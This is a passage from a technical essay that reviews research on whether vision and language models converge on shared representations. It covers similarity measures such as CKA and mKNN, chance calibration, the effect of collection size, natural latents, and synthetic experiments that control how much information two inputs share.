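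The usual compromise is a linear readout. In its defense, Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, argue that a single downstream neuron could compute the same weighted sum, so the next stage can immediately use whatever the readout recovers. A much stronger decoder can recover information even from heavily distorted activations. Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025), in *Readout Representation*, added noise to the activations of an image network, VGG19, until their correlation with the original activations was only 0.3. They then searched for an image whose activations came closest to the noisy ones. In the lower and middle layers, the image they found still had a correlation of at least 0.9 with the original image. But the search ran the whole network repeatedly, which no later layer could do, so the result doesn't show that later layers could use the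 recovered information.

The choice of test stimuli matters as much as the choice of decoder. Kriegeskorte and Douglas point out that a linear readout could distinguish one particular picture of a cat from one particular picture of a dog using signals from the retina, where nothing resembling the category "cat" exists. Adding more pictures doesn't solve this if the analyst trains and tests on the same ones, since a readout with many weights can memorise them. The readout has to succeed on cats and dogs that were not in the training pictures. A readout of the weather in the garden should also succeed on photographs in which the cat is out in the rain, because otherwise it may have learned to detect the cat instead of the weather.

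A linear readout that passes such a test in two networks shows that both carry the variable in an accessible form, which is considerably more than a CKA of 0.99 shows. It does not show whether the variable is redundant in the environment or whether either network uses it. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) treats RSA, CKA and Procrustes distance as measures of linear readout and describes a controlled experiment in which systems designed to have different internal organisation get matching decoding scores.

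## Vision and language models compared on captioned images

A vision model trained only on images and a language model trained only on text never receive the same input. If their representations still match, the match must come from something images and text have in common, so comparing the models partly tests whether that shared content is redundant in the environment. This is why the comparison by Huh and colleagues became the best-known evidence for convergence. Several groups have since re-examined it, often with the same captioned images and many of the same models, and have drawn different conclusions.

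### The original comparison

Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models with each other. They measured how well each model could be adapted to a range of visual tasks, and computed mKNN between the models on photographs of places. The models that did well on the tasks had similar representations, while the representations of weaker models varied more.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compares vision and language models using captioned images from Wikipedia. The vision model receives the picture, the language model receives the caption, and mKNN with ten neighbours measures how similar their representations are. The paper measures a language model's competence by how well it predicts ordinary web text.

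More competent language models matched the vision models more closely, and the relationship was roughly linear. Stronger vision models also matched the language models more closely. CLIP models scored higher than other vision models, as expected of models that learn from images and captions together. Language models that aligned more closely with DINOv2, a vision model trained without text, also did better on tests of common sense and school mathematics.

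The scores were low in absolute terms. Huh and colleagues discuss a score of 0.16, which means that, on average, fewer than two of the ten nearest pictures were also among the ten nearest captions. That is well above the chance level of about 0.01 but far below the maximum of 1. They left open whether the gap below 1 was mostly noise or a sign of major differences. They also noted that differences between sensors may limit convergence. For example, touch can convey an object's shape but not its colour.

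### Why ideal learners would agree

Huh and colleagues support their interpretation with an argument about contrastive learners. Contrastive training gives a network some pairs of observations that occurred close together and other pairs drawn at random. The network learns to give the first kind a large inner product and the second kind a small one. For an ideal learner f, the inner product of two observations x and x′ is

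⟨f(x), f(x′)⟩ = log [P(x, x′) / (P(x) · P(x′))] + constant.

The logarithm is the pointwise mutual information of x and x′. It compares how often they occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated. If each makes up 1% of observations and they form 0.1% of the pairs, they occur together ten times as often as they would by chance.

Huh and colleagues assume that events correspond one-to-one with pictures and with sentences. Two pictures then occur together exactly as often as the events behind them, and so do the two matching sentences. An ideal learner trained on the pictures and another trained on the sentences therefore learn the same table of similarities. If two events can share a caption, such as "a dog", their probabilities are combined in the language data but not in the image data, so the two tables can differ.

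*Reality and Practice* emphasises that such learners share a statistic about which observations occur together. Whether that statistic is related to natural latents depends on which observations are paired. In the garden with three bits, suppose each pair consists of the eastern and western photographs taken at the same moment. Each possible photograph has probability 1/4. An eastern and a western photograph with the same weather occur together with probability 1/8, twice the 1/16 expected by chance, while photographs with different weather never occur together. The ideal similarity therefore depends only on the weather, and the learner gains nothing by representing the cat or the bicycle.

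This holds for any exact natural latent Λ over two parts. The redundancy condition implies that two parts that occur together have the same value λ. The mediation condition implies that their joint probability is P(λ) · P(x₁ | λ) · P(x₂ | λ). Dividing this by P(x₁) · P(x₂) leaves 1/P(λ), so the detail private to each part cancels.

If each pair is instead a photograph and a slightly altered copy of it, the cat is just as useful as the weather, because the alteration preserves both. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for joint-embedding predictive architectures, networks that learn by predicting the representation of one view from another. It proves that models trained separately on different modalities learn the same representation, up to a rotation, if their training pairs relate the same states of the world. Networks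 trained on corrupted copies of a single observation learn a representation specific to their modality.

These results describe how training could lead networks to natural latents, but they don't establish that this happened in the models Huh and colleagues compared. The language models learned by predicting the next piece of text, and many vision models learn from altered or partly hidden copies of single images.

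### How much similarity arises by chance

A researcher can interpret a score only by comparing it with the score unrelated representations would produce. Gröger and colleagues showed that for CKA this chance level can be high and rises with the size of the networks.

Two layers that contain only independent noise can have a CKA well above zero. If each layer has d units recorded on n stimuli, any unit in one layer will correlate slightly with any unit in the other by chance, with a squared correlation of about 1/n. CKA adds up all d² such pairs. Dividing by each layer's similarity to itself leaves a score of order d/n when d is well below n. If the noise has the same variance in every unit, the score is about d/(n + d), so two layers of 1,024 units tested on 1,024 stimuli would have a CKA of about 0.5.

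In the original comparison, d/n ranged from 0.19 to 8. Real layers have a lower chance level than pure noise because most of their variance lies in relatively few directions, but that level still grows with the number of those directions. More capable models also tend to be wider, so chance similarity alone can make CKA appear to rise with capability. The chance level of mKNN is k/(n − 1) at any width.

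Choosing the pair of layers with the highest score inflates every similarity measure, including mKNN. Nobody knows in advance which layer of a vision model corresponds to which layer of a language model, so researchers compare all pairs and report the maximum. Two networks with 30 layers each give 900 comparisons, and the largest of 900 noisy numbers will usually be well above their average. Deeper networks have more pairs to compare, which makes a high score by chance more likely.

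Null calibration corrects for both problems. The researcher shuffles the captions so that each picture is paired with the wrong one, applies the same shuffle to every layer of the language model, and again takes the maximum over all pairs of layers. Shuffling leaves each network's representation intact and destroys only the correspondence between them. After hundreds of shuffles, the researcher finds the threshold τ that only 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. The calibrated score is

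(s − τ) / (1 − τ),

where s is the original score, or zero if s is below τ. With a threshold of 0.5, for example, a CKA of 0.6 becomes 0.2.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to the 1,024 captioned images from the original study and 204 pairs of vision and language models. It lowered the correlation between linear CKA and the language models' capability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for Procrustes distance fell from 0.89 to 0.39, while the one for mKNN stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that responds only to short distances showed no alignment after calibration, which suggests that the models place the same stimuli close together, but not at the same distances. Comparisons of language models with video models gave the same pattern.

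On this evidence, Gröger and colleagues proposed the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that networks converge to shared local neighbourhood relationships. They present it as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, since two representations with the same overall geometry must also have the same neighbours.

### Larger collections of images

The word "local" is misleading for a collection of 1,024 images drawn from all of Wikipedia. An image's ten nearest neighbours are the nearest 1% of the collection, and some may be quite unlike it because nothing closer is available. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) argues that two models can agree on neighbours in such a sparse collection simply because there are no better candidates.

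The paper's example is a photograph of a car. In a small collection, the only other vehicle may be the nearest neighbour for both models. In a large one, the vision model may find a car in the same pose while the language model finds a caption that names the same make of car. Both choices are reasonable, but they no longer match.

Koepke and colleagues kept the original 1,024 images as queries and searched for their neighbours in collections of up to 15 million. For DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA, mKNN fell from 0.135 to 0.008 with ten neighbours and from 0.058 to 0.001 with one. The lower scores are still far above chance, which for ten neighbours among 15 million images is less than one in a million. Scores for pairs of models from the same modality stayed between 0.35 and 0.62 as the collection grew, so a larger collection doesn't make agreement impossible. When the number of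 neighbours was kept at 1% of the collection, the agreement between vision and language remained stable.

Shi, Han and colleagues, in *From Plato to Aristotle*, found a similar pattern on another set of captioned images, COCO. As they increased the collection from 256 images to 16,384, the median mKNN score for vision–language pairs, computed with ten neighbours, fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. Scores for pairs of vision models fell much less, and scores for pairs of language models that differed only in their random starting points hardly fell. They attribute at least part of the vision–language fall to a change of scale, because the ten nearest neighbours in a larger collection lie closer to the query. Scores were comparable across collections when the number of neighbours was the same fraction of each collection.

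The two groups disagree little about the facts and differ mainly in emphasis. Both accept that mKNN with ten neighbours becomes a finer test as the collection grows. Koepke and colleagues treat failure on the finer test as evidence against convergence to a single representation, since identical representations would agree at every scale. This failure also changes how to read the calibrated result, because the neighbourhoods that survived calibration were coarse.

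Short captions might lower the scores, since they omit most of what a picture shows. To test this, Koepke and colleagues used photographs from ImageNet, a large collection sorted into classes, with machine-written captions of up to 500 words. Scores rose with caption length but levelled off at between 100 and 250 words. By then CKA between vision and language models had reached 83–92% of its value between vision models, while RSA had reached only 51–58%. RSA was highest, at 0.75, when they kept only the three largest directions of variation in each model. Adding the smaller directions lowered it to 0.55. These directions contained more than noise, since pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still agreed when they were included.

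Other results from the same test complicate the summary that vision and language models share coarse structure and differ in the details. When Koepke and colleagues compared only photographs within a class, the RSA score between vision and language models was 77–85% of the score between vision models. When they replaced each class by its average, so that only differences between classes remained, the vision-language score was 0.79, which is 84% of the 0.94 for the least similar pair of vision models. Relative to the agreement between vision models, vision and language models therefore agreed about as well within classes as between classes. The large collections give stronger evidence of a coarse match than the ImageNet test does.

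An image can have many valid captions, and a caption can describe many images. In another experiment, Koepke and colleagues added extra captions for each image, or extra images for each caption, and mKNN fell even though the models had not changed. They treat the drop as a limitation of the measure rather than evidence that the representations differ.

### Neighbours, distances and spanning trees

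The contrast between mKNN and CKA has a second possible explanation. mKNN is more local than CKA, but it also ignores distances, which CKA doesn't. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) set out to separate these two differences. To do this, they needed a score that covers the whole collection but records only which stimuli are related.

The comparison used the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the stimuli with the smallest total length. A tree over n stimuli has n − 1 links, and the score is the share of links that two models' trees have in common. On the same 204 pairs of models, every pair shared more links than chance would explain, even after calibration, and the overlap generally rose with model size. The score's correlation with mKNN across the pairs was 0.968.

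To measure how far the distances agree, You and colleagues gave each shared neighbour or link a weight of

exp(−|log D_X − log D_Y| / τ),

where D_X and D_Y are its lengths in the two models after rescaling. Here τ sets how strict the test is, and has nothing to do with the calibration threshold. A link that is 10% longer in one model than the other has a weight of 0.91 when τ is 1, 0.39 when τ is 0.1 and almost zero when τ is 0.01.

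| τ | Neighbour score remaining | Tree score remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

Some of this decline is built into the test, as You and colleagues acknowledge, because a stricter rule lowers the score of any imperfect match. More informatively, scores also rose less with model size under the stricter rules. They conclude that models converge on which stimuli are related, both locally and globally, but much less on how far apart the stimuli are.

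Shi and colleagues question the global part of this conclusion. A minimum spanning tree always links each stimulus to its nearest neighbour, since that is the shortest way to connect the stimulus to anything else. If stimuli have the same nearest neighbours in two models, the models' trees will therefore share many links, even if the rest of the trees differ. In 136 vision–language pairs, about 88% of the shared links were nearest-neighbour links. The tree score thus mostly measures the same thing as an mKNN score with one neighbour, which would explain a correlation of 0.968.

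The remaining links connect one cluster of neighbours to another, so only these could reveal global structure. Shi and colleagues found that models shared more of these links than expected by chance in 93% of pairs at middle layers and in every pair at final layers. This is some evidence that vision and language models share relations beyond nearest neighbours, but they could not establish that the overlap increased with model size.

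### Whether agreement rises with capability

Shi and colleagues also dispute the main negative result from null calibration, the loss of the trend in CKA. Their objection concerns the step that takes the maximum over layers. The chance level of CKA differs between layers because some spread their variance over many more directions than others. The layers with the highest chance level set the calibration threshold, but they may not be the layers with the best real match.

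Suppose a small model has a best CKA of 0.50 and a threshold of 0.20, while a larger model has a best CKA of 0.60 and a threshold of 0.45. Their calibrated scores are 0.38 and 0.27, so the larger model appears less aligned, even if its higher threshold came from a layer that wasn't part of its best match.

Shi and colleagues measured the correlation between model size and CKA in four families of language models, using the best pair of layers:

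| Language models | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend disappeared or reversed in the families where the largest chance level rose at least as fast as CKA, and it remained in Pythia, where CKA rose faster. When Shi and colleagues fixed the layers in advance, at the middle or the end of each network, calibration did not reverse the trend in any of the four families. They conclude that global convergence is still an open question. However, they tested only three sizes each of LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA, and the drop they predicted for Pythia did not occur.

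Limiting extreme activations before comparing models also affects mKNN. Huh and colleagues took this step, and with it the BLOOMZ models showed a positive trend at their middle layers, 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for mKNN after subtracting the chance level. When Shi and colleagues omitted it and only rescaled each vector to the same length, the trends became −1.00 and −0.92. This evidence covers one model family at one depth, but it makes the mKNN result less secure than its stability under calibration suggests.

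Newer language models have added to the dispute. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 models to see whether the recent ones fit the line relating competence to alignment in the original set. When they measured competence with four tests of knowledge and reasoning, the line predicted the new models' alignment less accurately than guessing their average would have. It predicted alignment somewhat better when they measured competence by text prediction or common sense, the kinds of measure the original study used.

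Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, suspected that the Wikipedia captions were a problem, since they are short and often describe little of the picture. Across 21 language models, alignment with the vision model DINOv3 on the Wikipedia images correlated at 0.46 with scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The correlation rose to 0.66 on DOCCI, a collection with careful, detailed captions written by people. It was still 0.59 with summaries a tenth as long as those captions, so caption quality seems to matter more than length. Alignment had no significant relationship with scores on a test of school mathematics.

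These two results are compatible, because a correlation across all the models can be positive even if the newest ones fall below the trend among the older ones. Herbst and colleagues used ten neighbours among 1,024 images, so their finding concerns coarse agreement. On a million Wikipedia images, Koepke and colleagues found that the trend vanished with ten neighbours and returned when the neighbours made up 1% of the collection.

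Better captions also help explain why the absolute scores are low. Using text-embedding models, which produce a single vector for a whole passage, Herbst and colleagues obtained mKNN scores above 0.3 on COCO and DOCCI, higher than the score between CLIP's image and text encoders, which are trained to match. Two models of the same modality scored about 0.5. Much of the gap between 0.16 and 1 therefore reflects poor captions and the limits of the score, though a gap between modalities remains.

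Everyday photographs may be an unusually favourable case. In *What Matters for Cross-Modal Alignment*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to align separately trained encoders without matched examples on five datasets, which included environmental sounds, chest X-rays and three-dimensional medical scans. They succeeded only on COCO. In the medical data, the directions the two modalities shared accounted for the smallest part of the variance.

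### What the shared neighbours have in common

A calibrated score above zero rejects the hypothesis that the two models arrange photographs and their captions independently. This is weak evidence of shared abstractions, because few people would expect independence from a competent vision model and a competent language model, and rejecting it does not show what the models share.

Suppose a researcher has 1,024 captioned photographs of 64 kinds of animal, with 16 photographs of each. Half the photographs of each animal show it against its usual background, such as grass for a cow. The other half show it against the usual backgrounds of eight other animals, one per photograph, with every background also appearing 16 times overall. The captions name only the animal, and the language model represents only the animal. The vision model represents only the background.

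For each item, each model now picks ten neighbours at random from the 15 others it represents identically. For a cow on grass, seven other photographs share both the animal and the background. Each of these has a (10/15)² chance of being on both lists, so the two lists share about 3.1 of their ten items on average. For a cow on a beach, they share none. The average overlap across all items is 0.16, which is sixteen times the chance level and the same as the score Huh and colleagues discuss.

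The animal is an exact natural latent over the picture and the caption. Each determines the animal, and once the animal is known, the caption provides no further information about the picture. But the vision model doesn't represent the animal, and the score is well above chance only because animals and backgrounds are correlated. If the collection grew to a million images with the same proportions, the overlap of the ten nearest neighbours would fall almost to zero, while the overlap of the nearest 1% would stay near 0.16. Koepke and colleagues found the same pattern. Real vision models certainly represent animals, so a failure to represent them is not a plausible explanation of those results, but the scores alone could not rule it out.

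Huh and colleagues' Platonic representation hypothesis says that models converge on a model of the whole distribution of events, so disagreement about fine detail counts against it. The natural abstraction hypothesis predicts a shared summary but allows each learner any amount of private detail, so a coarse match is roughly what it predicts. Disagreement about distances does not count against it either, since a natural latent remains the same variable when its scale is stretched. The evidence that weakens the Platonic hypothesis therefore largely does not weaken the natural abstraction hypothesis, mainly because the scores do not test its central conditions.

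A result from Herbst and colleagues seems closer to those conditions. They reduced each model to its largest directions of variation and found that about 100 dimensions captured most of the agreement between vision and language, although the language models had between 1,536 and 5,120. This fits the idea of a low-dimensional summary, but they selected those dimensions by variance within each model, not by whether both the picture and the caption determined them.

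Another difficulty is that people who had seen the pictures, or knew what they showed, chose what the captions say. Each caption is therefore already a human summary of its picture, unlike a second photograph taken from another direction. Alexei Efros, a co-author of *Back into Plato's Cave*, observed in Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* that the Wikipedia images and texts contained very similar information by design.

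*Reality and Practice* bases a different interpretation on this connection. Drawing on Ludwig Wittgenstein's later philosophy, it describes categories as useful compressions held together by overlapping resemblances, and argues that human practice, under physical constraints, connects vision with language. On this view, the shared geometry reflects that practice at one point in time, and the practice changes. This would fit Wentworth's claim that the relevant summaries are the ones people use, but it gives less support to his claim that physics supplies them. The vision models complicate this interpretation because many of them grouped pictures in ways that partly matched the text without ever receiving captions. Those groupings must have some basis in the images, although people also chose what to photograph.

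Even a perfect match would not show what the two models represent. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that researchers do not agree on what the representations are supposed to converge to. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, connect this to an old problem in the philosophy of mind. Suppose a state inside a system usually occurs when a dog is present, but a horse in poor light also triggers it. The philosopher Jerry Fodor asked why the state should then mean "dog", making its response to the horse a mistake, rather than "dog or horse in poor light". The state also correlates with the light reflected from the dog and with the image on the retina. Correlation cannot determine which of these the state represents, and comparing the state with a similar one in another system only adds another correlation.

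Null calibration removes matches that would occur if the representations were unrelated. Fodor's problem is different because it remains when the relationship is real, as it is between the animals and their backgrounds. Landau and Keren nonetheless suggest that calibration shows Fodor's problem arising in practice, because larger models offer more opportunities for accidental matches.

Relational structure may still narrow down what a representation encodes. *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks* (2025) compared small networks trained to recognise handwritten digits from different random starting points. Training methods that produced higher mKNN between networks also let a decoder identify the digit classes more accurately. But the researchers already knew the ten possible classes, and nobody has such a list for the contents of a large vision or language model.

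The definition of a natural latent could settle part of Fodor's question. Either of two photographs of a dog, taken from different directions, is enough to identify it as a dog but not to work out the exact pattern of light in the other. The redundancy condition therefore favours "dog" over the pattern of light. To apply this condition, a researcher would have to name the candidate variable and check whether each photograph determines it, which differs from counting shared neighbours.

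Landau and Keren, following the philosopher Nicholas Shea, argue that what a state represents depends partly on how later parts of the system use it and on how that use contributes to success at a task. They therefore recommend identifying the components that carry a representation and tracing their effects on the network's later processing. For the horse in poor light, this would mean finding out what the rest of the system does when the state occurs and whether that response succeeds only when the animal is a dog.

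## Training data with a controlled amount of shared information

When two networks receive the same photograph, they can agree because of any detail in it, including details found nowhere else. Networks that receive different inputs have fewer ways to agree. Suppose one network receives only the eastern photograph of the garden and another receives only the western one, and either network's activations alone determine some variable Z exactly. Each network computes its activations from its own photograph, so each photograph must also determine Z, which is the redundancy condition.

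A similarity score supports only a weaker version of this inference. A score above chance shows that the two sets of activations are statistically dependent, and therefore that the inputs are too, but it doesn't show that any variable can be determined from either input alone. For example, the two bits from the first section agree three times in four. Networks that each encode one of these bits have a CKA of 0.25, although only a constant can be determined exactly from either bit alone. Knowing one bit leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty about the other, out of a possible 1. If the bits agreed often enough to raise the CKA to 0.9, there would still be 0.17 bits of uncertainty. The comparison is therefore a good approximation to a test of redundancy only when the score is high.

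Captioned images weaken the test further, because each caption is a human summary of its picture. Data from two different laboratory assays of the same cells avoid this problem. People chose what the assays measure, but neither set of measurements is a summary of the other. *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (2026) reports a CKA above 0.6 between representations of two such assays in each of two datasets.

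CKA doesn't test the mediation condition, even with ideal data. Suppose both photographs of the garden also show whether a gate is open. Two networks that encode only the weather will have a CKA of 1, and the weather satisfies the redundancy condition. But it doesn't satisfy mediation, because someone who knows the weather can still use one photograph to learn about the gate in the other. The natural latent is the weather and the gate together, and the CKA is 1 even though both networks leave out the gate. Theorists sometimes assume mediation in their proofs. *Unimodal Augmentation-based SSL Objectives Induce Cross-Modal Alignment* (2026) proves that two separately trained networks must have a high CKA if both have a low training loss, and that a high loss in either one limits how high the CKA can be. The proof of that limit relies on the two representations being independent once their shared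 meaning is known, which is true in the paper's setting. Measuring CKA on real data doesn't test whether it is true there too.

### Redundancy for a task

With natural data, nobody knows exactly what two inputs share. Researchers can avoid this difficulty by generating the inputs themselves. However, the quantity they usually vary is task redundancy, the information about a label that both inputs carry. It comes from partial information decomposition, which divides the information that two inputs provide about a label Y into four parts:

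I(X₁, X₂; Y) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S.

R is the task redundancy, U₁ and U₂ are the information that only one input provides, and S is the synergy, which is available only from both inputs together.

In the original garden, where the photographs share only the weather, a label for the weather gives R = 1 bit and zero for the other terms. A label for the cat gives U₁ = 1 bit and R = 0. If the label records whether exactly one of the cat and the bicycle is present, neither photograph alone gives any information about it, and S = 1 bit. The photographs and their natural latent, the weather, are the same in all three cases. Changing the label can therefore change the task redundancy without affecting the redundancy condition, which concerns only the environment.

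### Networks trained on separate inputs

Tjandrasuwita, Ekbote and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Emergence of Multimodal Representation Alignment*, trained networks on a larger version of the garden. Each example consists of two lists of binary features,

x₁ = [x_r, x_u1] and x₂ = [x_r, x_u2],

where x_r appears in both lists and x_u1 and x_u2 each appear in only one. All the features are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1. The shared part x_r is therefore an exact natural latent, since each input contains it and nothing else connects them.

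The label is a non-linear function of eight features. Of these, U are private, divided as evenly as possible between the two inputs, and the other 8 − U come from x_r. As U rises from 0 to 8, the label goes from depending only on features that both inputs contain to depending only on private features.

Real inputs such as pictures and text also differ in form, so Tjandrasuwita and colleagues passed x₂ through a further network of up to about nine layers. They assumed this transformation was one-to-one, so that it changed the form of x₂ without removing information. They then trained a single-layer network to predict the label from x₁ and, separately, networks of one to ten layers to predict it from the transformed x₂. They computed CKA between the x₁ network and each x₂ network, using the highest-scoring pair of layers, and repeated the experiment with five random seeds.

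The highest CKA that any of the networks reached fell as U rose, with a rank correlation between −0.83 and −1.00, depending on how many layers the transformation had. Results were similar with other scores, including mKNN, and with deeper networks for x₁. These correlations show that the fall was consistent, but not how large it was.

More layers of transformation also lowered the highest CKA, with a rank correlation of −0.92 when U was 0. Since the transformation removes no information, CKA must have fallen because the shared features were harder to extract. Deeper networks could partly undo the transformation, but this raised CKA reliably only when the label depended mostly on shared features. The first column of results below gives the rank correlation between CKA and a network's extra depth (its number of layers minus the number in the transformation). The other columns give the correlation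 between CKA and accuracy for three transformations.

| Private features in the label (U) | CKA and extra depth | CKA and accuracy, 3 layers | 6 layers | 9 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.70 |
| 6 | 0.49 | −0.19 | 0.36 | −0.35 |
| 8 | −0.05 | −0.01 | −0.30 | 0.13 |

Similarity predicted accuracy fairly well when both inputs contained everything the label required. The relationship generally became weaker and more erratic as U rose, although with nine layers of transformation it was still strong when U was 4. Deeper networks were more accurate at every value of U. So when the inputs had many private features, networks became better at the task without their representations reliably becoming more similar. This limits the rule suggested by Huh and colleagues' results, that more competent networks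 have more similar representations.

### What the falling score follows

The fall in CKA could have two causes. The inputs might have shared less as U rose, or the networks might have represented less of what the inputs shared. The CKA formula for weighted lists of bits shows how different these possibilities are. Suppose each input has eight shared features and four private ones, and each network represents only the features its label uses, all with the same variance. For even values of U, the formula then gives

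CKA = (8 − U) / (8 − U/2),

which is 1 when U is 0, 0.67 when U is 4, and 0 when U is 8. If each network instead represented its whole input, CKA would be 8/12, or 0.67, for every label. Real networks also represent combinations of features, so their scores need not match these values, but a steady fall fits the first case and not the second.

This explanation requires the shared features to stay in the inputs when the label stops using them. The paper is ambiguous about whether they do. The main text describes varying U by choosing which features determine the label, which would leave the inputs unchanged. The appendix's notation gives x_r only 8 − U entries, so the shared part would shrink as U grows. But that notation also gives each input eight features in total, while the paper reports twelve. *To Align or Not to Align* (Fang, Zhang and Chan, 2025) reuses the design and describes eight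 shared features and four private ones per input. It reports 65,536 examples for each setting, which equals 2¹⁶, the number of possible combinations of eight shared bits and two sets of four private bits.

Untrained networks provide a more direct check, because their activations depend on the inputs but not on the labels. Tjandrasuwita and colleagues found that the similarity of untrained networks was the same at every value of U except 8. The shared part of the inputs therefore probably stayed the same from U = 0 to U = 7, and something about the inputs changed at 8. The trend holds without U = 8. If that setting had the lowest of the nine scores, the rank correlations over the other eight would still lie between −0.76 and −1.

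The environment contained the same natural latent in all eight settings, but the networks' similarity varied with how much of that latent helped predict the label. So a low similarity score between two networks is poor evidence that their inputs have little in common.

The result is also some evidence against a strong version of the convergence claim, in which learners represent a natural latent whenever their environment contains one. It isn't strong evidence against the version that Wentworth and Lorell's theorem supports, which concerns agents that predict all the observations and explain the dependence between them. Training a network to predict one label from one input doesn't require it to do either. The networks may also have kept the unused shared features at a low variance, where they would barely affect the CKA score. Fitting a linear readout for each shared feature would show whether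 they did.

This last possibility occurs in medical data. Sun and colleagues compared representations of CT scans with representations of the written reports on them. The two were significantly related for all 15 encoders tested, but linear CKA was only 0.01–0.09 because the shared directions carry little variance. For the everyday photographs and captions in COCO, it was 0.21–0.57.

### Changing the inputs instead of the label

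Tjandrasuwita and colleagues also tested the vision and language models that Huh and colleagues had compared, this time altering the captioned images from Wikipedia. Because they didn't retrain the models, a drop in the similarity score can't come from a change in what training rewarded.

In the first version of the study, Tjandrasuwita and colleagues deleted a percentage of the characters in each caption and replaced a percentage of the pixels in each picture with random noise. In the published version, they kept the pictures intact and had GPT-4, a language model, rewrite each caption in ten steps, until the last caption described something entirely different. In both versions, the highest mKNN fell as the alterations increased. In the published version, the rank correlation between the highest mKNN and the percentage altered was about −0.95 for each of five families of vision models.

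Better language models still tended to match the vision models more closely, but the advantage shrank. For DINOv2, the slope of the line relating similarity to language-model performance was 0.112 when GPT-4 had altered 10% of the caption's content, 0.071 at 50% and 0.024 at 90%. The rank correlation fell less, from 0.85 at 10% to 0.61 at 90%. Damaging the characters and pixels weakened the relationship faster, and it had largely disappeared by 25%.

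This experiment comes closer to varying redundancy in the environment, because both kinds of alteration reduce what a picture and its caption have in common. But a caption with a quarter of its letters missing is also unlike the text that a language model learned from, so the model may represent it badly even where a person could still work out the meaning. Rewriting a caption can also change its meaning without removing information. If the collection had no pictures of sunrises and GPT-4 changed every sunset in the captions to a sunrise, the word "sunrise" would identify the pictures of sunsets perfectly. Tjandrasuwita and colleagues checked that the rewritten captions became steadily less similar in meaning to the originals, but this doesn't measure how much information the captions still give about their pictures.

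Another of their datasets, AV-MNIST, pairs images of handwritten digits with recordings of people saying the same digits, so the shared part is known by construction. If the choice of recording depends only on the digit, then the digit satisfies mediation, since nothing else links a particular image to a particular recording. It also nearly satisfies redundancy, because a clear image or a clear recording is usually enough to identify the digit. The digit is therefore close to a natural latent, and it is also the label. On this dataset, similarity correlated with accuracy at 0.89 for the vision networks and 0.72 for the audio networks. On four datasets of video clips, where the task was to detect sentiment, humour or sarcasm, the correlations ranged from −0.64 to 0.44.

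### Forcing networks to agree

In all these experiments, the researchers let similarity arise by itself and observed when it went with accuracy. Fang and colleagues controlled it directly. They trained the two networks together on

total loss = task loss + λ · alignment loss,

where the alignment loss is contrastive and treats the two inputs of each example as a matching pair. Setting λ to 0 leaves the networks independent, and raising it forces them to agree more.

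On the synthetic data, contrastive training pushes both networks towards the natural latent, whatever the label is. An ideal contrastive learner represents only x_r, because detail that appears in only one input does not improve its objective, as the derivation for the eastern and western photographs showed.

The effect of λ on accuracy depended on how many of the label's eight features were shared. With six or eight shared, accuracy rose with λ and then levelled off. With four, it rose until λ was about 0.4–0.6 and then declined. With none or two, it fell steadily. CKA, mKNN and a version of CCA rose with λ in every case, even when accuracy fell.

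Similarity rose even when the inputs shared none of the label's features. Networks can't learn to match each other on new examples if their inputs have nothing in common, so these inputs must still have shared features that the label ignored. The rise also qualifies the conclusion by Tjandrasuwita and colleagues that intrinsic properties of the data limit how high similarity can go. They observed that limit in networks trained only on the label, and a different objective raised the scores on data of the same design.

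Training networks to agree can also remove information. In *Asymmetric Multimodal Learning* (2026), another study with synthetic data, a regression could no longer recover the private factors from the activations of networks trained only to align. Higher similarity between two networks may therefore mean that both have learned a shared variable better, or that both have discarded everything else. Only the first makes the networks more competent, though either could bring a network closer to representing only a natural latent.

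Tjandrasuwita and colleagues tested whether similarity between ordinary networks predicts when a contrastive loss, which pulls matching image and text representations together, will help. Using film posters and plot summaries, they measured how strongly language models' accuracy at recognising each of ten genres correlated with their similarity to vision models. They then fine-tuned a CLIP model with different amounts of contrastive loss. Weighting this loss more heavily generally improved accuracy for the four genres with the strongest correlations. For the other six, it made little difference or reduced accuracy.

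Fang and colleagues' results on natural data are less clear. For a text network predicting sentiment in the CMU-MOSEI videos, accuracy peaked at a moderate λ of 0.75, as it did with mixed labels in the synthetic data. In a sarcasm dataset, stronger alignment raised the accuracy of the vision network from 0.54 to 0.62 and that of the audio network from 0.58 to 0.66. But the test set has only 138 clips, so each gain amounts to about 11 more clips classified correctly.

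Fang and colleagues estimated the task redundancy of each dataset to relate these results to the synthetic ones, and at least one estimate looks wrong. For AV-MNIST, they put the task redundancy at 0.17 and the information found only in the images at 0.97. They use this imbalance to explain why stronger alignment slightly reduced the vision network's accuracy. By their figures, the recordings provide only 0.20 bits about the digit. Yet their audio network identified the digit at least 70% of the time, which is possible only if the recordings provide roughly 1.5 bits or more. The estimate may come from a version of the dataset with noise added to the recordings, which other researchers commonly use. In the clean version, the recordings should provide most of the information about the digit that the images do, so the vision network's loss of accuracy needs a different explanation.

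## Networks and human brains shown the same photographs

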